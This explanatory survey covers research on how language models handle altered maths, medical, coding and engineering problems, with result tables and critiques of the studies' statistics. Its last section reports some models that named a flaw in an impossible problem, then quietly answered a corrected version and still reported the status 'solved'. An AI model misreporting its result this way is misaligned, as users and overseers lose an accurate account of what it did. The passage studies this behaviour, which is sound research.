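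For the problems with no solution, the notice alone added 10.8 points on average. Its wording could mislead here, because a reader could take "guaranteed to be correct" as a promise that an answer exists. Adding another unsolvable problem as an example brought the total gain to 27.3 points. GPT-4.5 Preview rose from 13.1% to 58.1%, but DeepSeek-R1 rose only from 3.1% to 11.3%. An unsolvable example could also lead a model to reject problems that do have a solution, so anyone who uses this remedy should test it on those too.

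### Edits that keep the method and edits that defeat it

Every edit in RoR-Bench makes the usual method fail, so the results don't show whether models would also make mistakes after small edits that leave the method working. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of edit on the same problems. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high school competitions. Each problem has a *simple* version, usually with different numbers, that the original method still solves, and a *hard* version that it does not. Both kinds of edit change the correct answer.

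In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The question is how likely the three are to be sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of those are three people in consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12.

The hard version gives the presenters an order. The first must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The three must still sit together, but the second presenter must now be in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that all three had to sit together, but did not account for the order and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about three of its ten mistakes were this error.

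These are some of the results from February 2025. The models were tested without tools because a short program can solve many of the problems by trying every possibility.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2% | 82.8% | 67.0% |
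| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The three reasoning models with the highest scores did almost as well on the simple edits as on the original problems. By early 2025, the best models could therefore handle new numbers in a familiar problem, even a difficult one. All 18 models tested did worse on the hard edits.

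The hard versions also need more mathematics, so this drop does not measure inattention alone. Some have polynomials of higher degree, for example, or numbers too large for checking every case. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes the same criticism.

To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization, meaning that the model applied a learned method or assumption that no longer fit. The samples are small, so the percentages are rough. If 40% held for all of o1-mini's errors, memorization would explain its wrong answers on about 9% of the hard problems, and ordinary mathematical difficulty would explain those on another 13%.

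In one problem, o1-mini sometimes handled the harder of two changes but missed the easier one. The original problem asks for all whole numbers *n* that satisfy an equation, which has one solution, 5. The hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest solution. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13.

For all but three of the models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers to hard versions were familiar-answer errors in the strict sense, meaning that they matched the answer to the original. The models mostly reused a method or an assumption from the original, which produced a new wrong answer when the numbers changed. A tester who only looked for the original answer would miss most of these errors.

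Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking the altered one. This helped nearly all of them with the simple edits. With the hard edits, seeing the original corrected between 24% and 40% of the large commercial models' errors but also made many right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. Systems that look up similar solved cases before they answer would often give the model this potentially misleading example, because when the researchers used each hard version as a search query, its original almost always came first.

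The drops in RoR-Bench were far larger, although its problems are much easier. One likely reason is that the right answer in RoR-Bench is often that the cars never meet or that the problem has no solution, and exercises rarely have such answers. A hard version in MATH-Perturb still has an ordinary mathematical answer, which a model may reach by working through the problem.

### Changed names, changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

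A model can also react to a detail that should make no difference. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* with GSM8K, a popular set of math word problems for schoolchildren. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times to make 5,000 variants. The new names don't affect the answer, while the new numbers change the answer but not the method, like the simple edits in MATH-Perturb.

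Changing only the names had little effect, while changing the numbers had a larger one. When both were changed, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 87.0% on the 100 original questions to 79.1% on the variants. The strongest models' scores barely changed, with GPT-4o going from 95.0% to 94.9% and o1-mini rising from 93.0% to 94.5%.

A clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer can mislead models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

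With one such irrelevant clause added, GPT-4o answered 63.1% of questions correctly, o1-mini 66.0% and o1-preview 77.4%. The extra length does not explain these scores, because GPT-4o still got 88.0% right when the researchers added two clauses that did affect the answer, such as a cheaper rate later in a phone call and a discount on large bills.

The same habit could cause a model both to ignore the direction of the cars and to subtract the small kiwis. In school problems, cars usually meet and every number usually belongs in the calculation. A model that follows these patterns would miss an unusual condition in one problem and use an irrelevant number in the other. GPT-4o did badly on both kinds of test, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

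### What remained of the GSM-Symbolic results in 2026

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Two re-examinations in 2026 weakened the evidence for this conclusion. One corrected the statistics for questions with new names and numbers, and the other checked the irrelevant clauses added to questions.

The 100 original questions are a small sample, so the gap between scores on them and on the variants is less conclusive than it looks. Gemma 2 27B scored 92.0% on the originals and averaged 88.3% on the variants, a gap of 3.7 points. Its scores on the 50 sets of variants had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so their average seems accurate to within 2.6/√50, or about 0.4 points. The gap is about ten times that.

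But this calculation treats the 92.0% as exact. On another 100 questions of the same kind, the score would typically differ by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{100}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 points. A gap of 3.7 points could then easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant if one allows for this uncertainty in the way that other researchers had proposed.

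Treating the originals and the variants as unrelated samples is not quite right either. They come from the same 100 templates, and a template that is hard in one version is usually hard in the others. For the same reason, 50 variants of one question carry much less information than 50 different questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, handled both points with the model

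$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta v + u_t.$$

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, *v* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *u*<sub>t</sub> lets each template *t* have its own difficulty. β measures how much being a variant changes the odds of a right answer. To see how much β depended on the choice of questions, they refitted the model to each of 2,000 random samples of templates.

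They reran 20 of the open models from the original study, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and found a significant change in eight. A simpler method, which they had tried first, found a significant change in two more. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had judged minor. After they adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in only four of the eight models. In the other four, the larger numbers may simply have led to more arithmetic errors.

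The remaining models may still have had a small drop, since 100 templates are too few for the re-analysis to detect one. Most models in the original study scored somewhat lower on the variants, which could reflect a real effect, such as having trained on the published questions. But the fact that most models dropped is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same questions. If the original questions happened to be slightly easier, every model would score slightly lower on the variants.

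Długosz and colleagues did not test questions with irrelevant clauses added, which had produced the largest drops in accuracy. A rerun in March 2026 tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on such questions. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its versions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024.

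GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 of the questions. In one rejected clause, a review found that three of a basketball player's baskets were worth two points instead of three, which would change the total. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

Much of the drop in the rerun therefore came from clauses that a sensible reader might take into account. The exact share is uncertain because the filter was itself a language model, and *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* found that such filters also remove items that are sound but hard for models. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, although the questions it chose also showed no clear drop. Ambiguous clauses don't explain every error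 from 2024, however. The kiwi question has only one reasonable answer, and o1-mini got it wrong.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier models now handle differences in mathematics problems fairly well when the answer stays the same. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Golikov et al., 2026) applied 13 kinds of mechanical text edit to AIME competition problems and found frontier models largely resilient. Such results give little evidence of how models handle differences that change the right answer. The RoR-Bench and MATH-Perturb scores for those differences date from early 2025, and newer models may do much better.

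### Rewording that helps

Rewording a problem without changing its correct answer can also turn a model's wrong answer into a right one. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) collected word problems that small open models had got wrong. For each one, they found a problem with a similar sentence structure that the model had solved, then had a language model rewrite the failed problem to match the solved problem's structure.

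In one example, a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet, and Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far with a magic gemstone. The question is how far outside the reach of the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon using the gemstone. The model answered the original wording with 1,200 feet, the length of the throw. After the rewrite, it answered 200 feet, which is correct.

On GSM8K, reported accuracy rose from 48.3% to 59.7% for Mistral 7B, from 75.4% to 83.3% for Llama 8B and from 84.5% to 88.9% for Qwen 7B. Williamson and colleagues conclude that many of the errors came from unfamiliar sentence structure rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

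These figures overstate the benefit because they count only the failed problems. Rewording the solved ones would probably have made some of those answers wrong, and the figures exclude those errors. The rewrites also shortened the problems and removed distracting detail, so sentence structure may explain only part of the improvement. Still, the study shows that a wrong answer to one wording is weak evidence that a small model cannot do the mathematics.

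### Medical questions with the right option removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, August 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues altered the answer options of exam questions instead of the questions themselves. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test. A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them.

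*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one such question. A newborn has a foot that turns inward, which usually corrects itself. The right option was "Reassurance", meaning the doctor only needs to reassure the parents. When that option is removed, the model has to reject all the remaining treatments.

The researchers tested six models in March and April 2025 and asked each to reason step by step. All six did worse on the altered questions, but the article contradicts itself about three of the models, so the table gives both versions.

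| Model | Net loss out of 68, in the article's text | Right answers before and after, in the article's table |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 63 → 57 |
| o3-mini | 11 | 65 → 54 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 58 → 33 (a loss of 25) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23 | 60 → 42 (a loss of 18) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 63 → 40 (a loss of 23) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 55 → 29 |

The article's table lists the models in order of their losses, so sorting may have mixed up the numbers that stand for the models. Dolan's article and the summary in Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* both agree with the text. The confidence intervals also need care, because all their limits are multiples of 1/74, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from 74 questions instead of 68.

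The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least under either version, but they may also differ from the other four in ways other than reasoning.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same, but the task is different. The original question requires choosing the best option, which a model can often do without being sure, while the altered one requires deciding whether any of the options is good enough.

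Suppose a model can answer 50 of the 68 questions without guessing. On the other 18 it picks the most plausible option and is right 12 times, for a total of 62. When the right option is removed, the model can still identify that the answer is missing in the 50 cases, but its guesses on the other 18 are now all wrong. Its score falls by 12, about as much as o3-mini's, without any misreading or memorization.

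The test also can't show whether a model chooses "None of the other answers" when it is wrong, because it is correct in every altered question. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase in other questions would test this. It would also show whether models avoid the phrase in general, perhaps because it is seldom the right answer in exams.

The drops therefore mainly reflect how models handle "none of the others", and much less how carefully they read the case. Recognizing that no listed answer is right matters in medicine, where the right course may not be among the options being considered. Newer models should be better at this because they know more of the answers. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on unaltered questions from Japan's national medical exam. Testing careful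 reading would require changing a detail of the patient's case so that a different option on the same list became correct.

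## Programming tasks with one word flipped

A model's code is easy to check because a computer can run it on test inputs. Models have made familiar-answer errors in code since at least Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. In *Codex Hacks HackerRank* (2022), Codex failed 17 of 20 altered problems from a programming practice site, often by returning the solution to the original problem.

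Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, ran a larger test on 50 problems from LeetCode, a similar site. They made three kinds of edit, with up to ten edits in a row, each added to the ones before:

- deleting a tenth of the words
- flipping a pivotal word, such as "max" to "min"
- replacing a common noun with a technical term, such as "characters" with "graphemes"

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the flips and the technical terms. Each problem names the function the model must write, and this name often describes the task. The researchers therefore used two versions of every problem, one with the original name and one with the neutral name "solved".

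GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without reasoning, received every version. To save money, the three reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received only the flips and technical terms, and only with the name hidden. The six models wrote 11,853 programs.

### Grading by the old tests

The researchers ran every program on the tests for the original problem. Suppose the original asks for the maximum of a list, and one test expects 8 for the list 3, 8, 5. The altered problem asks for the minimum, which is 3.

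- A program that returns 8 passes the old test, because it solves the old task.
- A program that returns 3 fails the old test, because it solves the new task.
- A program that returns 5, or crashes, also fails the old test but solves neither task.

Passing the original task's tests is therefore good evidence of a familiar-answer error, as long as the edit changed the right answer, but failing them shows only that the program did something other than the original task.

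The table gives typical pass rates on the old tests.

| Edit | Function name shown | Function name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Words deleted | 85% | 65% |
| Technical term | 56% | 46% |
| Word flipped | 46% | 34% |

When the three models without reasoning were shown the name, 46% of their programs for flipped problems still solved the old task. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as reacting to the flip.

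The 85% success rate with words deleted is close to the rate on unaltered problems, so removing most of the text barely affected the models' performance. The paper is unclear about how much text was removed. Its results refer to removing 90% of the words, but the method as described removes a tenth of the *remaining* words at each step, which would leave about 35% after ten steps.

Passing is also not clearly a mistake here. Shortening a problem adds no new requirements, and the function name often identifies the original problem. Asking what the user wants might be the best response, but the prompt required code.

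### How many programs solved the new task

The 54% includes programs that did not solve the flipped problem. The models failed about 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems. If they failed the same ones after a flip, those account for 8 to 15 of the 54 points. The other 39 to 46 points come from the 85% to 92% of problems that the models could solve, so they reacted to the flips in about half of those. Some of the programs behind these 39 to 46 points will have solved neither task.

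The 54% figure also averages over sequences of up to ten edits. Pass rates fell as edits accumulated, and by the tenth edit they were below 30% for most of the models without reasoning. The reaction therefore probably occurred less than 54% of the time after a single flip, although the paper's abstract presents the figure as the effect of one flip.

Later flips can undo earlier ones. The researchers ended a sequence of flips when the same text appeared twice, but this check would miss a change from "maximum" to "minimum" and then to "largest". The original solution would then be right again, but a program that passed the original tests would still count as a failure to react to the change.

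Some edits may also have left the right answer unchanged. The researchers asked Claude to replace one word so that old solutions would fail, but the request did not mention opposites or quantities, and they acknowledge that some altered problems may still fit the old tests. So the 46% may overstate familiar-answer errors, and the 54% may overstate success. The paired score is unknown because nobody ran the programs on tests for the new tasks.

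### The effect of function names

Hiding the function name lowered pass rates by 10 to 21 points, but what this drop means depends on the edit. After deletions, the name may be the best remaining clue to the task, so hiding it makes the problem harder. After a flip, the name can contradict the text, as when a function called "findMax" must return a minimum. Hiding the name removes the contradiction, so the lower pass rate could mean that more programs solved the new task.

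It could also mean that more programs solved neither. The size of the effect is uncertain because the overall pass rates for flipped problems differ by 12 points, but the gap is only 3 to 6 points in the paper's step-by-step analysis.

Other experiments confirm that names influence how models read code. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), Shen, Xi and colleagues renamed functions and variables without changing what the programs did. When the new names came from an unrelated program, models tended to describe what the names suggested instead of what the code did. The larger models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, are now old. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that removing names also made models worse at predicting a program's output, even though the output does not depend on them.

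### Reasoning models and changed explanations

According to the abstract of *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, the reasoning models were less sensitive to changes in meaning than the other models. On flipped words, they passed the old tests 1.6 points more often, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference was significant only for technical terms, where it was 4.0 points. Two of the three comparisons are also between different models, such as o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

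Replacing one technical term with another is a poor test of whether models notice small differences, because the right answer often stays the same. In Ismailov and Asanova's main example, the task is to count the segments in a text, where a segment is an unbroken run of "non-space characters". They replaced "characters" with terms such as "glyphs", "graphemes" and "phonemes". All six models kept splitting the text at the spaces, which they count as a failure to adapt. But "the cat sat" has three segments whether its words consist of characters or graphemes, so the old program still gives a sensible answer.

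The same problem affects their finding that explanations changed while the code did not. For the reasoning models, they measured how much each explanation differed from the one for the original problem, on a scale where 0 means identical wording and anything above about 0.3 sounds noticeably different. Hiding the function name alone changed the typical explanation by 0.24, and technical terms changed it more. More than half of the explanations that differed by at least 0.3 came with a program that still passed the old tests.

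A user therefore shouldn't take a new explanation as evidence of a new solution. But the result doesn't show that the explanations were misleading. An explanation's score changes if it merely repeats the word "morphemes" from the prompt, and the models' settings included some randomness, so even a second answer to the same prompt would have been worded differently. The code became simpler in form as technical terms accumulated, but its behaviour on the tests stayed the same.

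### Grading by new tests

In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the main weakness of the LeetCode experiment by giving each altered task its own tests. GPT-5 changed one element of the logic in each reference solution, then edited the task description to match. Four programmers reviewed the altered tasks and judged most of them about as difficult as the originals.

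This test used open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 families. On MBPP+, a set of simple Python tasks, altering the tasks reduced accuracy by an average of 11.8% of its original value. On the harder BigCodeBench, the average reduction was 45.9%. Llama 4 Maverick's scores imply that altering the tasks lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to about 75% on MBPP+ and from 48.6% to about 29% on BigCodeBench. When GPT-5 only reworded the tasks, the average reductions across models were 0% on MBPP+ and 5.4% on BigCodeBench.

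The comparison with rewording is not quite fair, because the reworded tasks kept their original tests while the altered ones had new tests, which might have been stricter. The drop on the harder tasks may also have little to do with copying, since Maverick's programs were no more similar to the original solutions on those tasks than on the simple ones, where its accuracy barely fell. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.24 on the harder tasks and 0.27 on the simple ones.

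Kozyreva and Hoque (2026) examine failed programs more closely in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a widely used standard for digital signatures. The researchers generated 1,500 altered versions of its format, for example by swapping two fields or turning a minimum length into a maximum. For each version, they asked GPT-5-nano, a small model, to write a program that produced data in the altered format, and explicitly told it not to correct the format.

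| Outcome | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Correct | 17.5% |
| Followed the change but miscalculated the padding | 26.8% |
| Partly followed a change that made the format contradictory | 29.3% |
| Partly followed a workable change, for no apparent reason | 18.0% |
| Produced meaningless data | 7.1% |
| Ignored the change and produced the standard format | 1.1% |
| No working program | 0.2% |

Almost 99% of the programs did not reproduce the standard, so nearly all of them would count as having reacted to the edit under a test like the one on LeetCode problems, but only 17.5% were right. Complete familiar-answer errors were more common when the edit changed only a rule and not the layout, at 8.1%, though that is only 8 of 99 programs.

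### Tests for a program with one edited line

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, reversed the task by giving models a program and asking for tests that it would pass. They used eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they selected programs that passed all the tests it wrote. They then edited these programs and asked for new tests in a fresh session, so the model never saw the original and edited versions side by side.

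One program reads a number *n* and then *n* strings, and counts the different strings. A decisive edit made it skip the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected output of 10, but the edited program prints 9.

An average of 66.5% of the new tests passed after decisive edits, which changed a single line, compared with 78.9% after harmless edits, such as renaming a variable or adding a branch that does nothing. After decisive edits, GPT-5.2 passed 56.2% and GPT-5 Mini passed 82.9%. Of the 23,977 tests that failed after decisive edits, 99% would have passed on the original program.

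The drop from 100% exaggerates the effect of the edits. The researchers kept only programs for which a model's first set of tests was perfect, and a second attempt would probably have contained some mistakes even if the program hadn't changed. The 12-point gap between decisive and harmless edits is a better estimate of how much missing a change in meaning lowers scores, although the harmless edits touched more lines and some were designed to mislead.

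Haroon and colleagues attribute the failing tests to patterns the models learned in training. But an edit like the skipped string can look like a mistake, as some of the altered riddles do, and a model could work out the intended behaviour from the rest of the code without remembering the original. The experiment did not measure whether the models mentioned the odd edit.

### Familiar tasks with reversed instructions

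The flipped word can also be in the instruction. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off. They asked the models to answer multiple-choice questions "incorrectly" instead of "correctly", to report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

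The failure rate is the share of questions on which a model gave the ordinary right answer despite the reversed instruction, counting only questions it answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. This restriction avoids counting a wrong answer as following the reversed instruction when the model couldn't answer the question in the first place. The rates in the table are averages over three wordings of each instruction.

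| Model size | Reading questions | Science questions | Sentiment of social media posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 95.7% | 79.8% | 95.7% |
| 2B | 98.0% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 4B | 80.7% | 36.1% | 29.5% |
| 9B | 25.1% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| 27B | 4.2% | 0.5% | 2.7% |

The science questions come from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school exam questions. A model that picked one of the four options at random would fail 25% of the time, so the 9B model's 25.1% failure rate on reading questions is not clear evidence that it ignored the instruction. The smallest models' failure rates are far too high to come from random guessing.

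Those models may have understood the instruction but been unable to carry it out. On these three tasks, the researchers read the answer from the model's first output token, so the model had to find the right answer and reverse it without writing out any steps first. Reasoning mode would remove that restriction.

Inability does not explain every failure, however. On sentences from financial news, the 9B model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have nearly always followed one wording and usually failed to follow the other two. The larger model did not always follow instructions better. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27B model failed to double 17.7% of the answers, compared with 5.2% for the 9B model.

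### Near-identical instructions on newer models

Larger tests of recent models have mostly used instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine close variants of each of 541 instructions. Three reworded the instruction, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words".

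GPT-5, the best of 46 models, followed 95.9% of the original instructions but got all ten versions right in only 78.4% of cases. The lower figure mostly reflects the strictness of the measure. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of success on each version, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in

$$0.959^{10} \approx 0.66,$$

or 66% of cases. Its actual result was better because its failures tended to fall on the same instructions. Changed requirements were not especially hard for it. It got the original and all three variants right in 88.7% of cases when the requirement or task changed, 90.4% when only the wording changed, and 86.5% with an extra requirement.

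Smaller models were less consistent. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many answers fail. A 500-word answer satisfies both limits, so these failures are better evidence of instability than of the model overlooking the changed number.

Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can still greatly affect the answers of models from 2026 when they do not reason first. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. When the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words", 49.5% of answers had the right length, compared with 28.9% for "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

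Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the lower success rates, because a positive sentence with the number at the end did almost as badly. In a follow-up, nine of the models followed the plain instruction 54.9% of the time, the positive sentence "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" 36.7% of the time, and the "avoid" wording 33.8% of the time. The wording also changed the models' ranking, with Claude Opus 4.8 first on the plain instruction and fifth on "Use no word count except N".

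In real software projects, requirements often change during a conversation, as later messages replace or withdraw earlier ones. *SpecPath* (2026) compares how coding agents handle the same specification when it is given directly and when it is built up through such a conversation. Of 100 specifications that agents implemented correctly when given them directly, 35 led to a failure with at least one equivalent conversation. Some of these failures may be chance, since each specification had several conversations and an agent can fail on a second attempt even when nothing has changed.

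## Engineering problems that one changed value makes impossible

Flipping a word in a programming task usually leaves it solvable, but changing one value in an engineering problem can make it describe something that cannot exist, such as a beam that carries more than the load at which it collapses. The right response is then to reject the problem instead of calculating an answer.

Yang and Wang gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems in late September 2026. Each pair has a valid version and an impossible version, which differ in one value or assumption. There are six pairs for each of these flaws:

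- A steel beam on three supports carries more than its collapse load.
- A gauge shows the end of a beam moving down when it must lift.
- A curved strip serves as a snap switch but is too shallow to snap.
- A turbine disk spins faster than its burst speed.
- A disk shrunk onto a shaft supposedly stays tight after a test that loosens it.

The models had no tools, and most ran at high reasoning effort.

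To make sure the answer keys were right, Yang and Wang solved every problem with two programs that used different methods, and kept only the problems where the programs agreed on every number to one part in a million. For a beam's collapse load, one method considers the ways the beam could fold and finds the smallest load that would cause any of them. The other finds the largest load that forces inside the beam can balance without exceeding the strength of the steel. The first result cannot be below the true collapse load and the second cannot be above it, so if they agree, both are right.

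A third program, the structural simulator OpenSees, confirmed all the flaws in the two kinds of beam problem and the strip problem. Only the first two programs were used to check the turbine disk and shrink fit problems.

### A gauge reading that contradicts the beam

One problem has a beam 7.8 m long lying on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Loads of 130 kN and 510 kN press on it at 3.7 m and 6.2 m from the left end. Together they act like a single load at

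$$\frac{130\times 3.7+510\times 6.2}{640}\approx 5.7\ \text{m}.$$

The bed could support a perfectly stiff beam along its whole length only if this point lay in the middle third, between 2.6 m and 5.2 m. With the point at 5.7 m, the left end must lift. The real beam also bends, and when the calculation includes this, the left 2.15 m of the beam lifts off the bed and the left end rises by 3.49 mm.

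In the valid version, a gauge at the left end shows this rise of 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, it shows the end 2.84 mm *lower* than before. Nothing else differs, and both versions ask the same five questions. The impossible version drew four kinds of reply, including three from Anthropic's Claude models (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku):

- GPT-6-Astra reported "cannot solve", because it had calculated a rise of about 3.49 mm.
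- Fable 5.1 pointed out the same contradiction, but then ignored the gauge, gave the answers for a lifted end and reported "solved".
- Sonnet 5 took the gauge as proof that the end had stayed down, and gave answers for a beam that touches the bed along its whole length.
- Haiku 4.5 used the reading as the movement of the end and based its answer on it.

### Rejections and false alarms

Every reply had to include a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt contained no warning that a problem might be flawed. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it left out a required answer. Rejecting a valid version counted as a false alarm.

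The table gives the results out of 30. "Both right" counts the pairs in which a model solved the valid version and rejected the impossible one, and dividing that count by 30 gives the paired score.

| Model | Valid solved | Impossible rejected | Both right | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 26 | 29 | 25 | 0 |
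| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 16 | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 22 | 17 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Three models had a perfect paired score. Better solvers generally rejected more impossible problems, but not always. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, GPT-5.5 solved 16 and Opus 4.8 solved 19, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible versions and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. Rejecting a problem can be easier than solving it, because a model that finds the collapse load can reject the problem even if it would get one of the other answers wrong.

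The valid versions also show that gpt-oss-120b's score on the impossible problems is misleading. This open model from OpenAI rejected more impossible problems than Opus 4.8, but it also rejected 14 valid ones. Each time, its only stated reason was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models identified the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

A model with a perfect score on these problems can still miss flaws in others. Yang and Wang also tested models on 20 pairs of more standard problems, whose flaws included missing data and false premises. Opus 5.5 rejected 18 of the 20 flawed versions, GPT-6-Astra 16 and GPT-5.6-Sol 13. When a prompt told them to check for flaws and gave them a status for reporting them, all three models rejected all 20. They could evidently find the flaws, but without that prompt they did not always look for them or report them.

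### Stating the flaw and reporting "solved"

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In all 12 replies, the model stated the flaw. In 11 of them, it then answered a corrected problem and still reported "solved".

Eight of the 11 replies ignored the contradictory gauge, as in the example. In two others, Opus 5 was asked for the bending that remained in a beam after a load above its collapse load was removed, but calculated it for the largest load the beam could carry. In the last, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight fit as loose. The twelfth reply, from Opus 5, gave a number that matches no possible state of the beam.

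Two AI models labelled the replies without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed on 94% of the 232 missed flaws they labelled from all the models, but no human expert checked the labels. The claim that the models answered a corrected problem has better support, because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions of corrected problems. However, the sample is only 12 replies to eight different problems, and six of those replies are to two gauge problems.

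Weaker models failed in other ways. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, but in 5 of those it gave numbers for the impossible state. In 14 problems, Sonnet 5 made a calculation that should have revealed the flaw and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Haiku 4.5 showed no sign of checking in 21 problems.

In other subjects, models also notice flaws without acting on them. In *CausalT5k* (2026), a test of reasoning about cause and effect, five models named the flaw in an argument in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named it and then ignored it in their answer. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) found that a Claude model mentioned the problem in 69.7% of its wrong answers to unanswerable questions, and a GPT model did so in 60.4% of its own.

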